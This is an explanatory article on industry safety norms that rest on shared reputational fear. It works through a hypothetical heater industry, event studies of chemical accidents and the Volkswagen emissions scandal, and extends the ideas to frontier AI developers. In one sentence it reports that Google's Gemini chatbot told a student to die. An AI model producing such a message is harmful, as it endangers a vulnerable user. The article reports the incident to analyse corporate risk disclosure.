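# Safety norms that depend on every firm fearing the same reputational damage

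## What is a safety norm that rests on shared reputational fear?

Companies in the same industry sometimes all follow a safety practice that no law requires, such as testing a product for longer than they must or holding it back. One explanation is that each company fears a visible failure would damage its own reputation and that of the whole industry. Economists, management scholars and philosophers have studied parts of this under headings such as collective reputation, industry self-regulation and social norms.

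In a hypothetical case, four companies make electric heaters, and each has designed a model that a household could leave running all night. No law forbids selling these models. Each company thinks its model would sell well but can't rule out that a few units will catch fire. For years, all four keep the models off the market, though they have signed no agreement. Managers at all four would give the same reason: a house fire would make the news, shoppers would drop that brand, many would stop buying heaters of any brand, and the government might ban them all.

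On that account, the four companies are following a *reputational norm*, an informal safety practice that firms keep because each expects a breach to damage its reputation or its industry's. A *breach* is an act by one firm that the norm forbids, whether or not harm follows, so a company that sells the overnight heater breaches the norm on the first day of sales even if no unit ever catches fire. A firm's *risk tolerance* is how much expected loss it accepts for a given gain. It depends on the firm's estimate of the danger, the weight it gives to losses, and its reputational exposure, which is how much it would itself lose if it caused a public failure. The four companies may differ a lot in risk tolerance, but the norm holds as long as each of them thinks selling the heater isn't worth the risk.

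### Law, codes and conviction

The manager's reason may not be the real one, since the same empty shelves could have other causes. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) starts from the economic historian Douglass North's distinction between formal constraints, such as rules and laws, and informal ones, such as norms and conventions. The state penalizes companies that break a law, and a company can pay the fine without any customer hearing of it. An industry can also write a formal code and police it. *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, by Yue and Ingram, studies the New York Clearing House Association, an association of commercial banks that had formal means of inspecting, punishing and excluding its members. The heater companies have no such means, so any punishment would come from shoppers, newspapers and legislators, whom nobody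 directs. Such loose arrangements are common partly because, as Barnett and King point out, antitrust law in many industries forbids a central body to control and sanction its members.

Moral conviction is harder to separate from fear, because a company acting on either one does the same thing. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, developed a way to distinguish such motives for child marriage. They sort practices by why people are willing to follow them. People follow a moral rule because they believe it is right, whatever others do. They follow a social norm if they expect both that others in their circle will follow it and that those others think everyone should. In a "rational response", each person works out what is in their own interest, and all happen to reach the same answer.

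A reputational norm fits this scheme awkwardly. If a heater company fears only for its own brand, its restraint is close to a rational response, since it would hold back even if it had no rivals. Restraint out of fear for the industry's standing is conditional in Bicchieri's sense, because it protects that standing only if the other three companies hold back too. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* argues that when a norm cuts against self-interest, expecting others to comply is not enough, and may even tempt people to free-ride; they must also expect disapproval and perhaps punishment from their own community. Heater companies, though, expect these mostly from outsiders, who may not be watching.

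### The reputation commons

Three of the four companies would suffer for a fire they had no part in. In 2002, Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett named this predicament the *reputation commons* problem. As Barnett and King restate the idea, a firm's reputation consists of observers' judgments of its actions over time. Firms share a reputation commons when observers can't judge each firm separately, so one firm's actions change what observers think of the others and any firm can damage the reputation of all.

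The term "commons" comes from shared pastures and fisheries. A boat that takes too many fish keeps its whole extra catch, while the loss of breeding stock falls on every boat, so each crew has a reason to overfish even though all end up poorer. A heater company that breaks the safety norm likewise keeps all its sales but shares the reputational damage with its rivals. The biologist Garrett Hardin, writing in 1968, thought an unregulated commons would naturally end in ruin. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed, through case studies of fisheries, forests and aquifers, that users could avoid ruin where they were able to negotiate rules, observe one another and enforce their agreements. Heater companies that have never met can do little to negotiate, monitor or enforce a shared safety norm.

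The comparison with fish stocks has limits. Stocks usually shrink gradually as many boats each take a little too much, whereas one fire could ruin the reputation of every heater maker. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* (2014) argues that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" public good, meaning that its level depends on the worst contributor, so three careful companies cannot make up for a careless fourth. Reputation also depends on what people believe, so a shared interest in it is only partly a shared interest in safety. Fish recover when boats catch less, but heater makers might restore their reputation by advertising, without changing the heaters. Yue and Ingram report that critics of self-regulation suspect industries of doing this.

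Outsiders have some reason to blame a careful company for a careless one's accident. Firms in one industry use similar technology and methods, so a failure at one is evidence about the rest. Yue and Ingram add that outsiders often lack the knowledge to tell firms apart, or find it too hard to get, and that extreme events weigh too heavily in people's impressions of a group. Even professional investors can struggle to tell firms apart. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject. The sample is small and the respondents judged their own expertise, but ordinary customers are probably no better at judging firms.

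A firm that can make outsiders see it as different from its rivals is no longer part of the reputational commons, so their failures no longer damage its reputation. Yue and Ingram doubt that many firms manage this. Activists sometimes target companies with high standards because those companies are more likely to give in.

### Two different fears

The heater manager mentioned lost customers and a government ban together, but they affect a company differently. Microsoft's annual filing of August 2018, reproduced in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), warned investors of a version of each. It said that flawed or controversial AI products might bring the company "brand or reputational harm", and that bad data practices "by Microsoft or others" could impair the acceptance of AI. The words "or others" describe a reputation commons. The filing is evidence that Microsoft had considered both dangers, but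 not that it delayed any product because of them.

A company that causes a safety failure can lose its own customers' trust, and a better-known brand has more to lose. A company would fear this even if it had no rivals and coordinated with no one. But the fear depends on what customers care about. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyer. Buyers have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers, so the market punishes that kind of harm less reliably.

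A backlash against the whole industry, such as a boycott, a new regulation or a refusal to insure, can hurt a company even if its own customers never lost faith in it. Barnett and King distinguish such collective sanctions from shared reputation, since regulators may treat firms alike simply because one rule is easier to administer than many. For example, the US government charged all chemical producers a fee towards cleaning up toxic waste dumps when it could not establish which companies had contributed to them.

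The backlash may well be the larger loss in total but restrain each firm less, because each firm bears only its own share. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes this argument about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the industry's catastrophic risks are largely collective because the developers share a reputation. He expects a purely self-interested developer to cut corners while its competitors bear most of the harm. The size of these spillovers (the harm or benefit to other firms from one firm's accident) has to be measured.

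### Why the belief must be common

The heaters' danger keeps them off the shelves only if each company believes that people would notice a fire and blame the maker or heaters in general. Each company must also believe that its three rivals expect the same.

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, built a mathematical model of the noticing. A developer gains an amount *b* whenever a user adopts its product and pays an extra cost *c* if it makes the product safe. Users can pay for news that correctly says whether a developer is safe with probability *q*. If every user follows the news, a safe developer earns *qb* − *c* on average and an unsafe one earns (1 − *q*)*b*, from which it follows that safety pays only when

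(2*q* − 1)*b* > *c*.

If the news is right 90% of the time, safety is profitable as long as it costs less than 80% of what the developer gains from adoption, but if the news is right only half the time, safety is never profitable. In the full model, users may also ignore the news or follow a worthless source, and safe development still collapsed when reports were too unreliable or when the news or safety cost too much. Each developer in the model has its own reputation, so the result concerns customers' trust and does not address an industry's shared reputation.

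An accident can attract public attention without leading to blame. Barnett and King quote research by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Elke Weber on why some accidents cause far more alarm than others. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because the public thinks it understands trains. A small incident at a nuclear waste store or a genetic engineering laboratory can have enormous consequences if people read it as a sign of worse to come. If that is right, reputational fear should be strongest around new technologies and fade as they become familiar, even where the danger has not changed. It should also be weak for harms that nobody can trace. Askell and colleagues mention a gradual loss of trust in online sources, for which it would be difficult to hold any one company responsible.

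The belief about rivals is the easiest to overlook. Philosophers call a fact *mutual knowledge* when everyone in a group knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* explains that this implies nothing about what anyone thinks the others know. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose all four heater companies privately dread a fire, but one of them suspects that a rival does not. It then expects the rival to sell, in which case its own restraint would protect nothing and lose it the market. It may therefore sell first, and the norm fails even though every company is afraid. David Hume argued in 1740 that useful conventions would disappear if people did not know what behaviour to expect from one another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In practice, companies need only reasonable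 confidence about their competitors, not the infinite series. Askell and colleagues think common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation.

The opposite error is also possible. Bicchieri and colleagues describe *pluralistic ignorance*, in which a norm survives because people are mistaken about what others believe. They illustrate this with an experiment in which one player proposed how to split ten dollars and another could accept or refuse. Proposers guessed on average that 79% of responders would think it fair to let a coin decide between an even and an uneven split, but 52% did. Proposers were more likely to choose the coin when they expected more responders to approve of it. Heater makers could make the same kind of mistake, although company boards are not laboratory players. Each firm might privately stop worrying about fires but keep following the norm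 because it supposes that the others still worry. Such a norm looks stable from outside but could collapse the first time a firm breaks it.

### Telling fear from its competitors

The fact that a practice is widespread does not show why people follow it. Bicchieri and colleagues propose testing this by changing people's expectations and seeing whether their behaviour changes too. When the test is applied to companies, each explanation of a practice leads to different predictions.

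| Why firms hold back | What should end the restraint | What should leave it standing |
|---|---|---|
| Reputational fear | Lower exposure; a breach that causes no outcry; a new firm with little to lose | New managers with different moral views |
| Law | Repeal, or an end to enforcement | A new firm with no brand to protect |
| Formal industry code | The collapse of the body that inspects and punishes | Public indifference |
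| Moral conviction | Evidence that the product is safe; new managers | Secrecy; a rival's commercial success |
| Cost or weak demand | Cheaper production; more buyers | Public indifference |

The entry of an unexposed firm is the most useful of these events, and the easiest to misread. If a start-up with no other products begins to sell overnight heaters, that shows only that the start-up did not share the other four firms' restraint. This would be equally true if the four had acted from conscience. It does suggest that the law was not what held them back, unless the start-up is breaking it. The four firms' response is better evidence of their motives. If they follow within weeks, before anyone could know whether the heaters catch fire, they were probably not holding back out of conviction. If they follow after two years without a fire, they may simply have learned that the product is safe.

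A company close to bankruptcy has little reputation left to protect, but it also has little money for a court to take, so the threat of being sued weakens along with the reputational fear. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. Watching how a company behaves as it has less reputation to lose is therefore a much better way to distinguish reputational fear from a criminal ban or a licence requirement than from liability for damages. A company's behaviour where outsiders cannot see it is clearer evidence. If a heater maker ran the overnight model in its own staff hostel but kept it out of the shops, it would be showing more concern for its reputation than for preventing fires.

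Askell and colleagues observe that AI companies' motives besides profit, such as a wish not to hurt people, will generally also push them towards responsible development, so a firm may have several sufficient reasons for the same restraint. If it keeps holding back after its reputational exposure falls, fear was not necessary, though it may still have been sufficient. Asking managers settles little, because, as Bicchieri and colleagues warn, people asked about a sensitive practice tend to give the answer they think respectable, which for a company is that it acted from conscience. Researchers also can't remove a company's brand to see what it does, so the evidence has to come from events that changed one firm's exposure while the law and the technology stayed the same.

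## Does one company's accident harm its competitors?

Each heater company in the example expects to lose customers too if a rival's product catches fire. Researchers have used share prices and sales to test expectations like this in several real industries. Competitors usually lose something when one company has an accident, but the average loss is small, and some gain.

### Why outsiders judge a company by its group

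The standard explanation comes from the economist Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993; final version 1996). Outsiders see each member's past conduct imperfectly, so they judge that member partly by what others in the group have done. They would have no use for the group's record if they saw everything a member had done, but they must see some of it, or nobody would gain a reputation by behaving well.

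In Tirole's model, an employer decides whether to give a worker an important task or a minor one. The important task earns the employer *H* if the worker is honest and *D* if the worker cheats, while the minor task earns *h* or *d*, with *H* > *h* > *d* > *D*. If *p* is the chance that the worker will be honest, it follows that the employer should offer the important task only when

*p*(*H* − *h*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *D*).

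Some workers never cheat and some always do. The rest, whom Tirole calls opportunists, cheat when the gain is worth more to them than their reputation. Employers discover only some past cheating.

The group's conduct affects *p*. Suppose that of 100 workers, 50 never cheat, 10 always cheat and 40 are opportunists, and that employers catch half of the cheaters. If the opportunists behave, 95 workers have clean records and 90 of them are honest, so a worker with a clean record has a 95% chance of being honest. If the opportunists cheat, 75 workers have clean records but only 50 are honest, and the chance drops to 67%. An employer who needs to be 80% sure will then refuse everyone the important task, including the 50 who have never cheated, so the opportunists no longer have any reason to keep their records clean.

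In Tirole's model, a brief lapse can do lasting damage. After one period in which cheating is unusually tempting, many workers have bad records and so have less to lose by cheating again. Newcomers are suspected too, and if the suspicion lasts long enough, they also cheat. A short crackdown does not undo the damage, though Tirole offers this as a suggestive example, not a general result.

Tirole had officials and employees in mind, and management scholars later extended the argument to companies within an industry. If the argument does apply to companies, a shared reputation restrains heater makers only while that reputation is good, because a company gains little by being careful in an industry that customers already distrust.

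### Accidents at chemical plants

Barnett and King looked for this effect in the US chemical industry between 1980 and 2000 using an event study, a method for estimating how much a piece of news changed a company's value. They used about a year of earlier prices to work out how each company's shares normally moved with the stock market. The *abnormal return* is the actual return minus the one this relationship predicts. If the market rises by 1% and a share that normally matches it falls by 0.5%, the abnormal return is −1.5%. Barnett and King added up these returns over the five days after each accident.

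They found 359 possible accidents by searching newspapers and kept 92. They dropped accidents that hurt nobody, because these barely moved even the responsible company's share price, and accidents that coincided with other company news. They also left out the worst accident, the December 1984 leak of poisonous gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The final data had 30,751 observations, each pairing an accident with a company that had chemical operations but had not caused it.

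An average accident, with three or four injuries, cost the responsible company about 1.4% of its share value. Over the whole period, it cost another company in the same line of business about 0.15%, plus another 0.83% if an employee died. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies about 0.3%, and in the five years after Bhopal it cost them about 1.1%. From 1990 the loss was negligible. By then the industry's trade association had introduced Responsible Care, a programme that committed members to safety codes and to explaining their risks to people living near their plants.

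Comments from people in the industry at the time are consistent with the rise after Bhopal. One insurance broker said the disaster had given underwriters "an excuse to say no" to chemical companies, and underwriters were treating even harmless operations with suspicion. Union Carbide's chairman called Bhopal an issue for the whole industry, although he had an obvious interest in saying so.

The 30,751 observations come from only 92 accidents, and chemical shares tend to rise and fall together, so the evidence is weaker than the number of observations suggests. Only about 4% of the observations, equivalent to three or four accidents, date from before Bhopal, which makes the 0.3% figure uncertain. The statistical models explain just 1% to 2% of the variation in returns, but this is less worrying because many other kinds of news move share prices in any given week. Barnett and King admit that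 the losses may seem too small to justify founding Responsible Care, and they take no position on whether the losses prompted it. They think companies were more afraid of another large disaster, and data from 92 smaller accidents cannot show how much that would have cost.

It is also unclear why the losses disappeared. Barnett and King tested whether memories of Bhopal had faded, but the time since the disaster explained nothing further. Members of Responsible Care did not lose less than non-members when another company had an accident, which suggests that the programme did not mark them out as safer. Instead, accidents at members' own plants now did less harm to other companies, so a company that stayed out of the programme got as much protection as one that joined. Since earlier studies had found that members cut pollution no faster than others, Barnett and King suspect that the programme's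 openness reassured people, though they did not measure how open members were.

Responsible Care members may also have gained steadier share prices. In *Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush*, Barnett (2007) found that chemical companies' share prices fluctuated more after Bhopal, and that the fluctuations later subsided for members but not for non-members.

### Recalls, a reactor and poisoned painkillers

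Barnett and King cite older studies that found the same kind of damage elsewhere. In 1985, Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman reported that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% on average. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. Joanne Hill and Thomas Schneeweis found that US electricity companies as a group lost value after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Mark Mitchell estimated that makers of non-prescription drugs lost $4.06 billion after somebody poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982. The crime presumably made people wonder how easily someone could tamper with other brands.

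Not every accident has such effects. *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility* (Corbet, Larkin and McMullan, 2020) reviews several studies that found little or no reaction. One covered 209 energy accidents between 1973 and 2007 and detected no significant change in share prices, even after the more expensive accidents. Its explanation was that investors expect energy companies to have accidents and allow for them in advance. That fits Slovic and Weber's argument that accidents alarm people less when they involve a familiar technology.

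The reaction may also be brief. Corbet and his co-authors studied 77 industrial incidents in the United States. Those caused by safety violations led to the largest falls in the responsible companies' share prices, but the unusual fluctuations mostly subsided within two weeks.

### When a rival's failure is good for business

A customer who stops trusting one heater company might buy from another. Barth, Eckert and colleagues (2021), in *Spillover Effects from the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal*, describe two opposing effects on competitors. Under the *contagion effect*, competitors lose because people suspect them of the same fault or because the whole industry's reputation suffers. Under the *competitive effect*, they gain customers and skilled staff from the company in trouble. Share prices reflect only the sum of the two, so a spillover close to zero could mean that competitors were unaffected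 or that a large loss and a large gain cancelled out.

An accident at one company can both help and harm its competitors. Corbet and his co-authors describe research on airline crashes, after which rivals could pick up the affected airline's passengers but might also face stricter safety rules. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the consultancy Brattle, uses the chipmakers Intel and AMD to explain how bad news for one company can raise the other's share price. Brattle warns that such effects can lead analysts to overstate or understate how much the news mattered.

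The Volkswagen scandal is the best-documented case in which some companies lost and others gained. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in its diesel cars that turned on the full emission controls only during official tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of pollution. *Shareholder Value Effects of the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal on the Automotive Ecosystem*, by Jacobs and Singhal, estimates that Volkswagen's direct suppliers lost an average of 2.69% of their market value in the following week. Barth and colleagues' summary of that study says that parts makers that did not supply Volkswagen gained. European carmakers lost value, while carmakers from elsewhere showed no significant change.

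*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) compared US sales of different makes of car before and after the Volkswagen emissions scandal. It estimated that the scandal reduced what buyers would pay for other German companies' cars by $2,057 on average and cut those companies' annual sales by 34.6%. Buyers seem to have been judging German engineering, so a shared reputation may cover only part of an industry.

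Barth and colleagues calculated that Volkswagen lost 27.4 billion euros of market value in five trading days and that its competitors together lost 18.3 billion. But 40% of the competitors lost nothing, and the effect on share prices was statistically significant only among the European ones. *Caught red-handed* estimates that 33 American automotive companies lost about $6.44 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that carmakers outside Europe were unaffected, but the American sample includes suppliers, and a dollar total does not show whether ordinary market movements could have produced the loss.

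Investigators and journalists later connected most carmakers with emissions problems of some kind, so investors and buyers who suspected the rest of the industry in 2015 may have been making a reasonable guess.

### What decides between harm and gain

These cases suggest that how much an accident harms competitors depends mostly on whether buyers can tell companies apart and whether regulators punish only the company responsible or everyone who makes the product.

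| | Regulators punish the company | Regulators punish the whole category |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyers can tell companies apart** | Rivals probably gain customers | Rivals gain customers but face new restrictions |
| **Buyers cannot tell companies apart** | Rivals lose sales | Rivals lose sales and face new restrictions |

When buyers can't tell which products are safe, one company's accident can reduce its competitors' sales. Barnett and King report that news of contaminated spinach reduced sales of all salad products, because shoppers avoided salad instead of changing brands. Regulators can also spread the harm. According to Barnett and King, by 2008 US regulators had approved no new nuclear plants since Three Mile Island. Trout adds that after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. An operator with an excellent safety record could not have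 avoided the shutdown by winning over customers. Regulators may still have good reasons to treat a whole category alike, since a common rule is simpler and gives officials fewer opportunities to take bribes from individual companies.

If buyers can tell heater companies apart, each company has more to fear from a fire in its own product, because its customers can easily switch to a rival. It has less to fear from a rival's fire and may even profit from one. It would therefore have good reason to keep its own heaters safe but little reason to press its competitors to do the same.

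### The missing evidence on AI companies

Nobody appears to have published a study of how an accident at one AI developer affects its rivals' share prices. The nearest is *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), which examined five US financial companies. Their shares lost an average of 21.04% after AI incidents, while the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. The sample is very small, and a loss of a fifth is so large that other bad news may have contributed. The study is also weak evidence of how investors would treat frontier AI developers, since it covers only financial firms.

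Other research addresses different questions. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied how AI service failures affect the value of the companies that have them. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures how share prices respond to progress, in the form of new models from developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Even the direct costs of AI incidents are uncertain because, as Alfi and Cone (2026) point out in *Mapping the unknown*, there is no consistent method of tracking them.

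A study of rival developers' share prices could also miss damage to their reputations. Barnett and King found that accidents moved the share prices of large companies much less, probably in part because large companies have other sources of income. Alphabet, which owns Google, earns most of its money from advertising, so an AI failure could badly damage public trust in its chatbot but barely affect its share price.

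### Dangers that the fear leaves out

A company can lose value after an accident without losing any reputation, because investors expect it to pay fines and damages. Corbet and his co-authors describe a 2005 study by Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues of 478 environmental violations, after which the companies' shares fell by 1.69% on average. For the 148 companies where the researchers could compare the two, the loss in value was not significantly larger than the penalties. They concluded that legal penalties, rather than reputational damage, had disciplined these companies. By contrast, Barth and colleagues estimate that Volkswagen's reputational losses were up to five times its direct losses.

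One likely reason is that Volkswagen had deceived its own customers, whereas pollution from a factory mostly harms people who buy nothing from it. The market gives such people little protection, just as it gives little to pedestrians endangered by faulty brakes. Trout concludes that protecting them then depends much more on the law.

Fear of reputational damage is also weak when harm is slow or spread over many people. *Whose Risks Count?* compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to investors. US law requires listed companies to disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, so these filings are a rough guide to which harms a company expects to cost it money. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to the supply of information,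 to democracy or to the distribution of power.

Two incidents involving Alphabet in November 2024 illustrate the difference. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a kind of harm Alphabet had already mentioned in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, a risk Alphabet didn't mention in its filings before or afterwards. An omission doesn't prove that nobody at Alphabet was worried, because the filings are written to inform investors. Still, the gap between 67% and 2% is too wide to be explained by careless drafting.

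*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reviews 962 AI incidents and concludes that identifying a culprit does not necessarily lead to more accountability. Publicity can sometimes help. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings. But mining injuries are easy to count, and each one happens at a particular company's mine. A loss of readers across a country's independent newspapers is much harder to report in one company's financial filings.

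Companies may fear rare catastrophes too little, even when these would be highly visible and easy to trace. People tend to neglect dangers they have never experienced, and Trout thinks this is especially likely in a young industry led by optimistic founders. The chemical industry's history gives some support to this, since investors reacted much more strongly to ordinary accidents after Bhopal than before it, when greater alarm might have helped prevent the disaster.

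Even a company that estimated the danger perfectly would have too little reason to prevent it, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 million. If it cared only about its own losses, it would refuse to spend $20 million a year on a precaution that removed the danger. If the accident would also destroy nine competitors of the same size, the ten companies together would expect to lose $100 million a year, which is still only a tenth of the expected harm.

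## When does breaking the norm pay, and how does one breach spread?

The losses most likely to deter a company from launching a dangerous product are its own. Suppose a start-up joins the four heater companies. It too could sell a heater that customers leave running all night, and it must decide whether the sales are worth the risk of a fire. Simple algebra shows when it will sell the heater and how its decision changes the choice facing the other four.

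### The condition for a breach

A company gains *g* by selling the overnight heater. It believes the heater has a probability *p* of causing a fire, and its exposure, *L*, is what it would lose if that happened. If *k* rivals are already selling, the company loses business worth *b* to each of them for as long as it holds back.

A company that holds back loses *bk*. A company that sells keeps that business and gains *g*, but expects to lose *pL*. It therefore breaches the norm if

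*g* + *bk* > *pL*.

This condition leaves out the harm to rivals because a company whose heater starts a fire doesn't bear the other companies' losses. A fire started by a rival's heater would hurt the company whether or not it was selling too, so that risk doesn't affect its choice. Shared fear therefore gives each company a reason to want the others restrained, but a company is deterred from selling only by the loss it would suffer if its own heater started a fire.

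These numbers are invented for illustration, with money in millions of dollars. Each company would gain 10 by selling, loses 8 to each rival that sells before it does, and estimates the chance of a fire at 5%. The four established companies have exposures of 1,000, 600, 400 and 300, and the start-up's is 100.

| Exposure (*L*) | Expected loss (*pL*) | Rivals already selling (*k*) | Gain plus business kept (*g* + *bk*) | Decision |
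|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0 | 10 | Sells |
| 300 | 15 | 1 | 18 | Sells |
| 400 | 20 | 2 | 26 | Sells |
| 600 | 30 | 3 | 34 | Sells |
| 1,000 | 50 | 4 | 42 | Holds back |

Before the start-up arrived, the norm was secure, because even the least exposed of the four companies would have faced an expected loss of 15 for a gain of 10. The start-up's expected loss is only 5, so it sells. The company with an exposure of 300 then loses enough business that it sells too, and two more companies follow in turn. Only the largest does not sell, because selling would save it 42 but expose it to an expected loss of 50.

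The start-up's decision brings it a net gain of 5 but hurts the industry as a whole. If a fire in its heater would cost each of the other four companies 200, the decision imposes an expected loss of 40 on them. The start-up also takes 32 of their business if they all hold back.

A single optimistic company can break the norm even if every company has a lot to lose. If the start-up's exposure were 250 instead of 100, its expected loss would be 12.5 and nobody would sell. But if the start-up then came to believe that the chance of a fire was 3%, while the others still believed 5%, its expected loss would fall to 7.5. It would sell, and the same three companies would follow.

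### How one breach becomes four

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of chain in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person in his model has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. He imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts rioting unprompted, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and the rest follow in turn until everyone is rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first rioter would be alone, although the two crowds are almost identical.

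A heater company's threshold is the number of rivals that must breach the norm before it does too. In the example, the thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6. The largest company has only four rivals, so it never sells. If the company with an exposure of 300 had an exposure of 400 instead, it would compare 18 with 20 and hold back, and the start-up would be the only seller. An outsider who saw four sellers in one industry and one in the other might conclude that the first was far more reckless, even though the industries differed only in one company's exposure.

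Some AI developers' safety policies make this dependence on rivals explicit through competitor clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards in response to what other developers do.

The chain also depends heavily on *b*. In the example, the start-up takes 8 from each of four rivals but gains only 10. This is a strong assumption, though it could hold if the start-up sold very cheaply. If *b* were below 5, the start-up would still sell and nobody would follow. *b* should be high where customers buy one product instead of another, and close to zero where the new product attracts people who would otherwise have bought nothing. A breach in a separate part of the market may therefore leave the norm intact elsewhere.

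A breach can spread through evidence of safety as well as through lost business. If the start-up's heaters cause no fires, the other companies may conclude that the product is safer than they thought. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes this effect in a mathematical model of two companies deciding when to release an AI system. Because the two systems rely on similar methods, the safety of one is evidence about the other. The model's formulas imply that if a company thinks its system has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and the correlation between the two risks is 0.8, a safe release by its rival lowers that estimate to 10%.

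The fall is so large because an unsafe system in this model always causes a catastrophe as soon as a company releases it, so one period without a catastrophe proves that the rival's system is safe. Real accidents usually take longer to happen. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all overnight heaters share a design flaw, and that the flaw gives each company a 10% chance of a fire each year. Without the flaw there are no fires, so each company's overall chance of a fire is 5% a year, as in the example. If four companies sell for a year without a fire, that estimate should fall to about 4%. This small drop cuts the largest company's expected loss from 50 to 40. The last company then sells too, because it would save 42 by selling.

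Its reasoning is sound, but the evidence is weak. Even if every heater had the flaw, there would be about a two-in-three chance of a year without fires. The rarer the accident, the weaker the evidence from a year without one, and managers who treat such a year as proof of safety will lower their estimates of the risk too far. A fire during that year would have raised every company's estimate and perhaps restored the norm.

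An observer should be able to tell the two routes apart by their timing. Companies that are losing customers have a reason to follow at once, while those that want to learn from the first seller have a reason to wait, since the first seller is taking the risk.

### Why one company tolerates more risk

The start-up in the example sells because its exposure is small. Its brand is young, and it has no other products whose sales a scandal could damage. A larger company usually has more to lose but may also have more customers to sell to, so its decision depends on its exposure relative to its gain. Before anyone else has moved, a company sells if it thinks the chance of a fire is less than its gain divided by its exposure (*g*/*L*), which is 10% for the start-up and 1% for the largest company. If managers mind each dollar lost twice as much as they value a dollar gained, the company behaves as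 though its exposure were twice as large.

A company can also have a small exposure because it is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Trout reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that such companies take less care. But he also describes the economist Randolph Beard's 1990 argument that a company may spend more on prevention if it expects an accident to bankrupt it, because any money it saved would then go to its creditors or victims. As the legal economist Steven Shavell observes, this effect matters less when accidents are unlikely, so it offers little protection against rare disasters.

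Trout asked whether frontier AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages. That is about the most that commercial insurers could cover, not an estimate of the possible harm. Using figures from mid-2025, which are now out of date, he thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could pay, but that smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere might go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money, depending on how their investors reacted.

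Trout was surprised to conclude that the industry's main problem was not judgment-proofness, which means having too few assets to pay the damages a company might owe. He doubted that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash. His doubt is only an intuition, but a company with plenty of assets might still take a risk for other reasons.

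One reason a firm might break the norm is that it fears going out of business before any accident happens. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric (2017) in which either an accident or poor profits can bankrupt a company. If an accident is the greater threat, the owners could lose all their future profits as well as their present assets, so they may take more care than is best for society. If poor profits are the greater threat, spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely, so the company takes less care than one would expect from its lack of assets alone.

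This could easily reverse the start-up's decision. Suppose a fire would wipe out the start-up's entire value of 250, and selling the overnight heater would cut its chance of going bankrupt this year from 40% to 30%. That reduction is worth 25 to its owners, which raises the gain from selling from 10 to 35. The start-up therefore sells, because the gain is far above its expected loss of 12.5.

Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind and assumed that spending on safety never increases profits. A heater company might win customers by making a safer heater, which would weaken the effect. Trout also cites studies in which companies with low profit margins had less safe products or more injuries at work. That fits the theory, but the reason may instead be that such companies can't afford precautions.

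Trout thinks AI start-ups face the same pressure, because they lose large sums and must keep growing to attract investors. He doesn't expect them to neglect every kind of safety. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, so a company that fixed this would gain an advantage over its rivals, but preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reward. He cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which about 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, though the survey doesn't show that competition caused the shortfall they saw.

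Finally, a company may be as exposed and as solvent as its rivals but believe the product is less dangerous than they think. It may be right, perhaps because it has designed a better heater, in which case the norm was keeping a useful product off the market. But the company that moves first is often the one that most underestimates the danger.

### Why more companies make a mistake likelier

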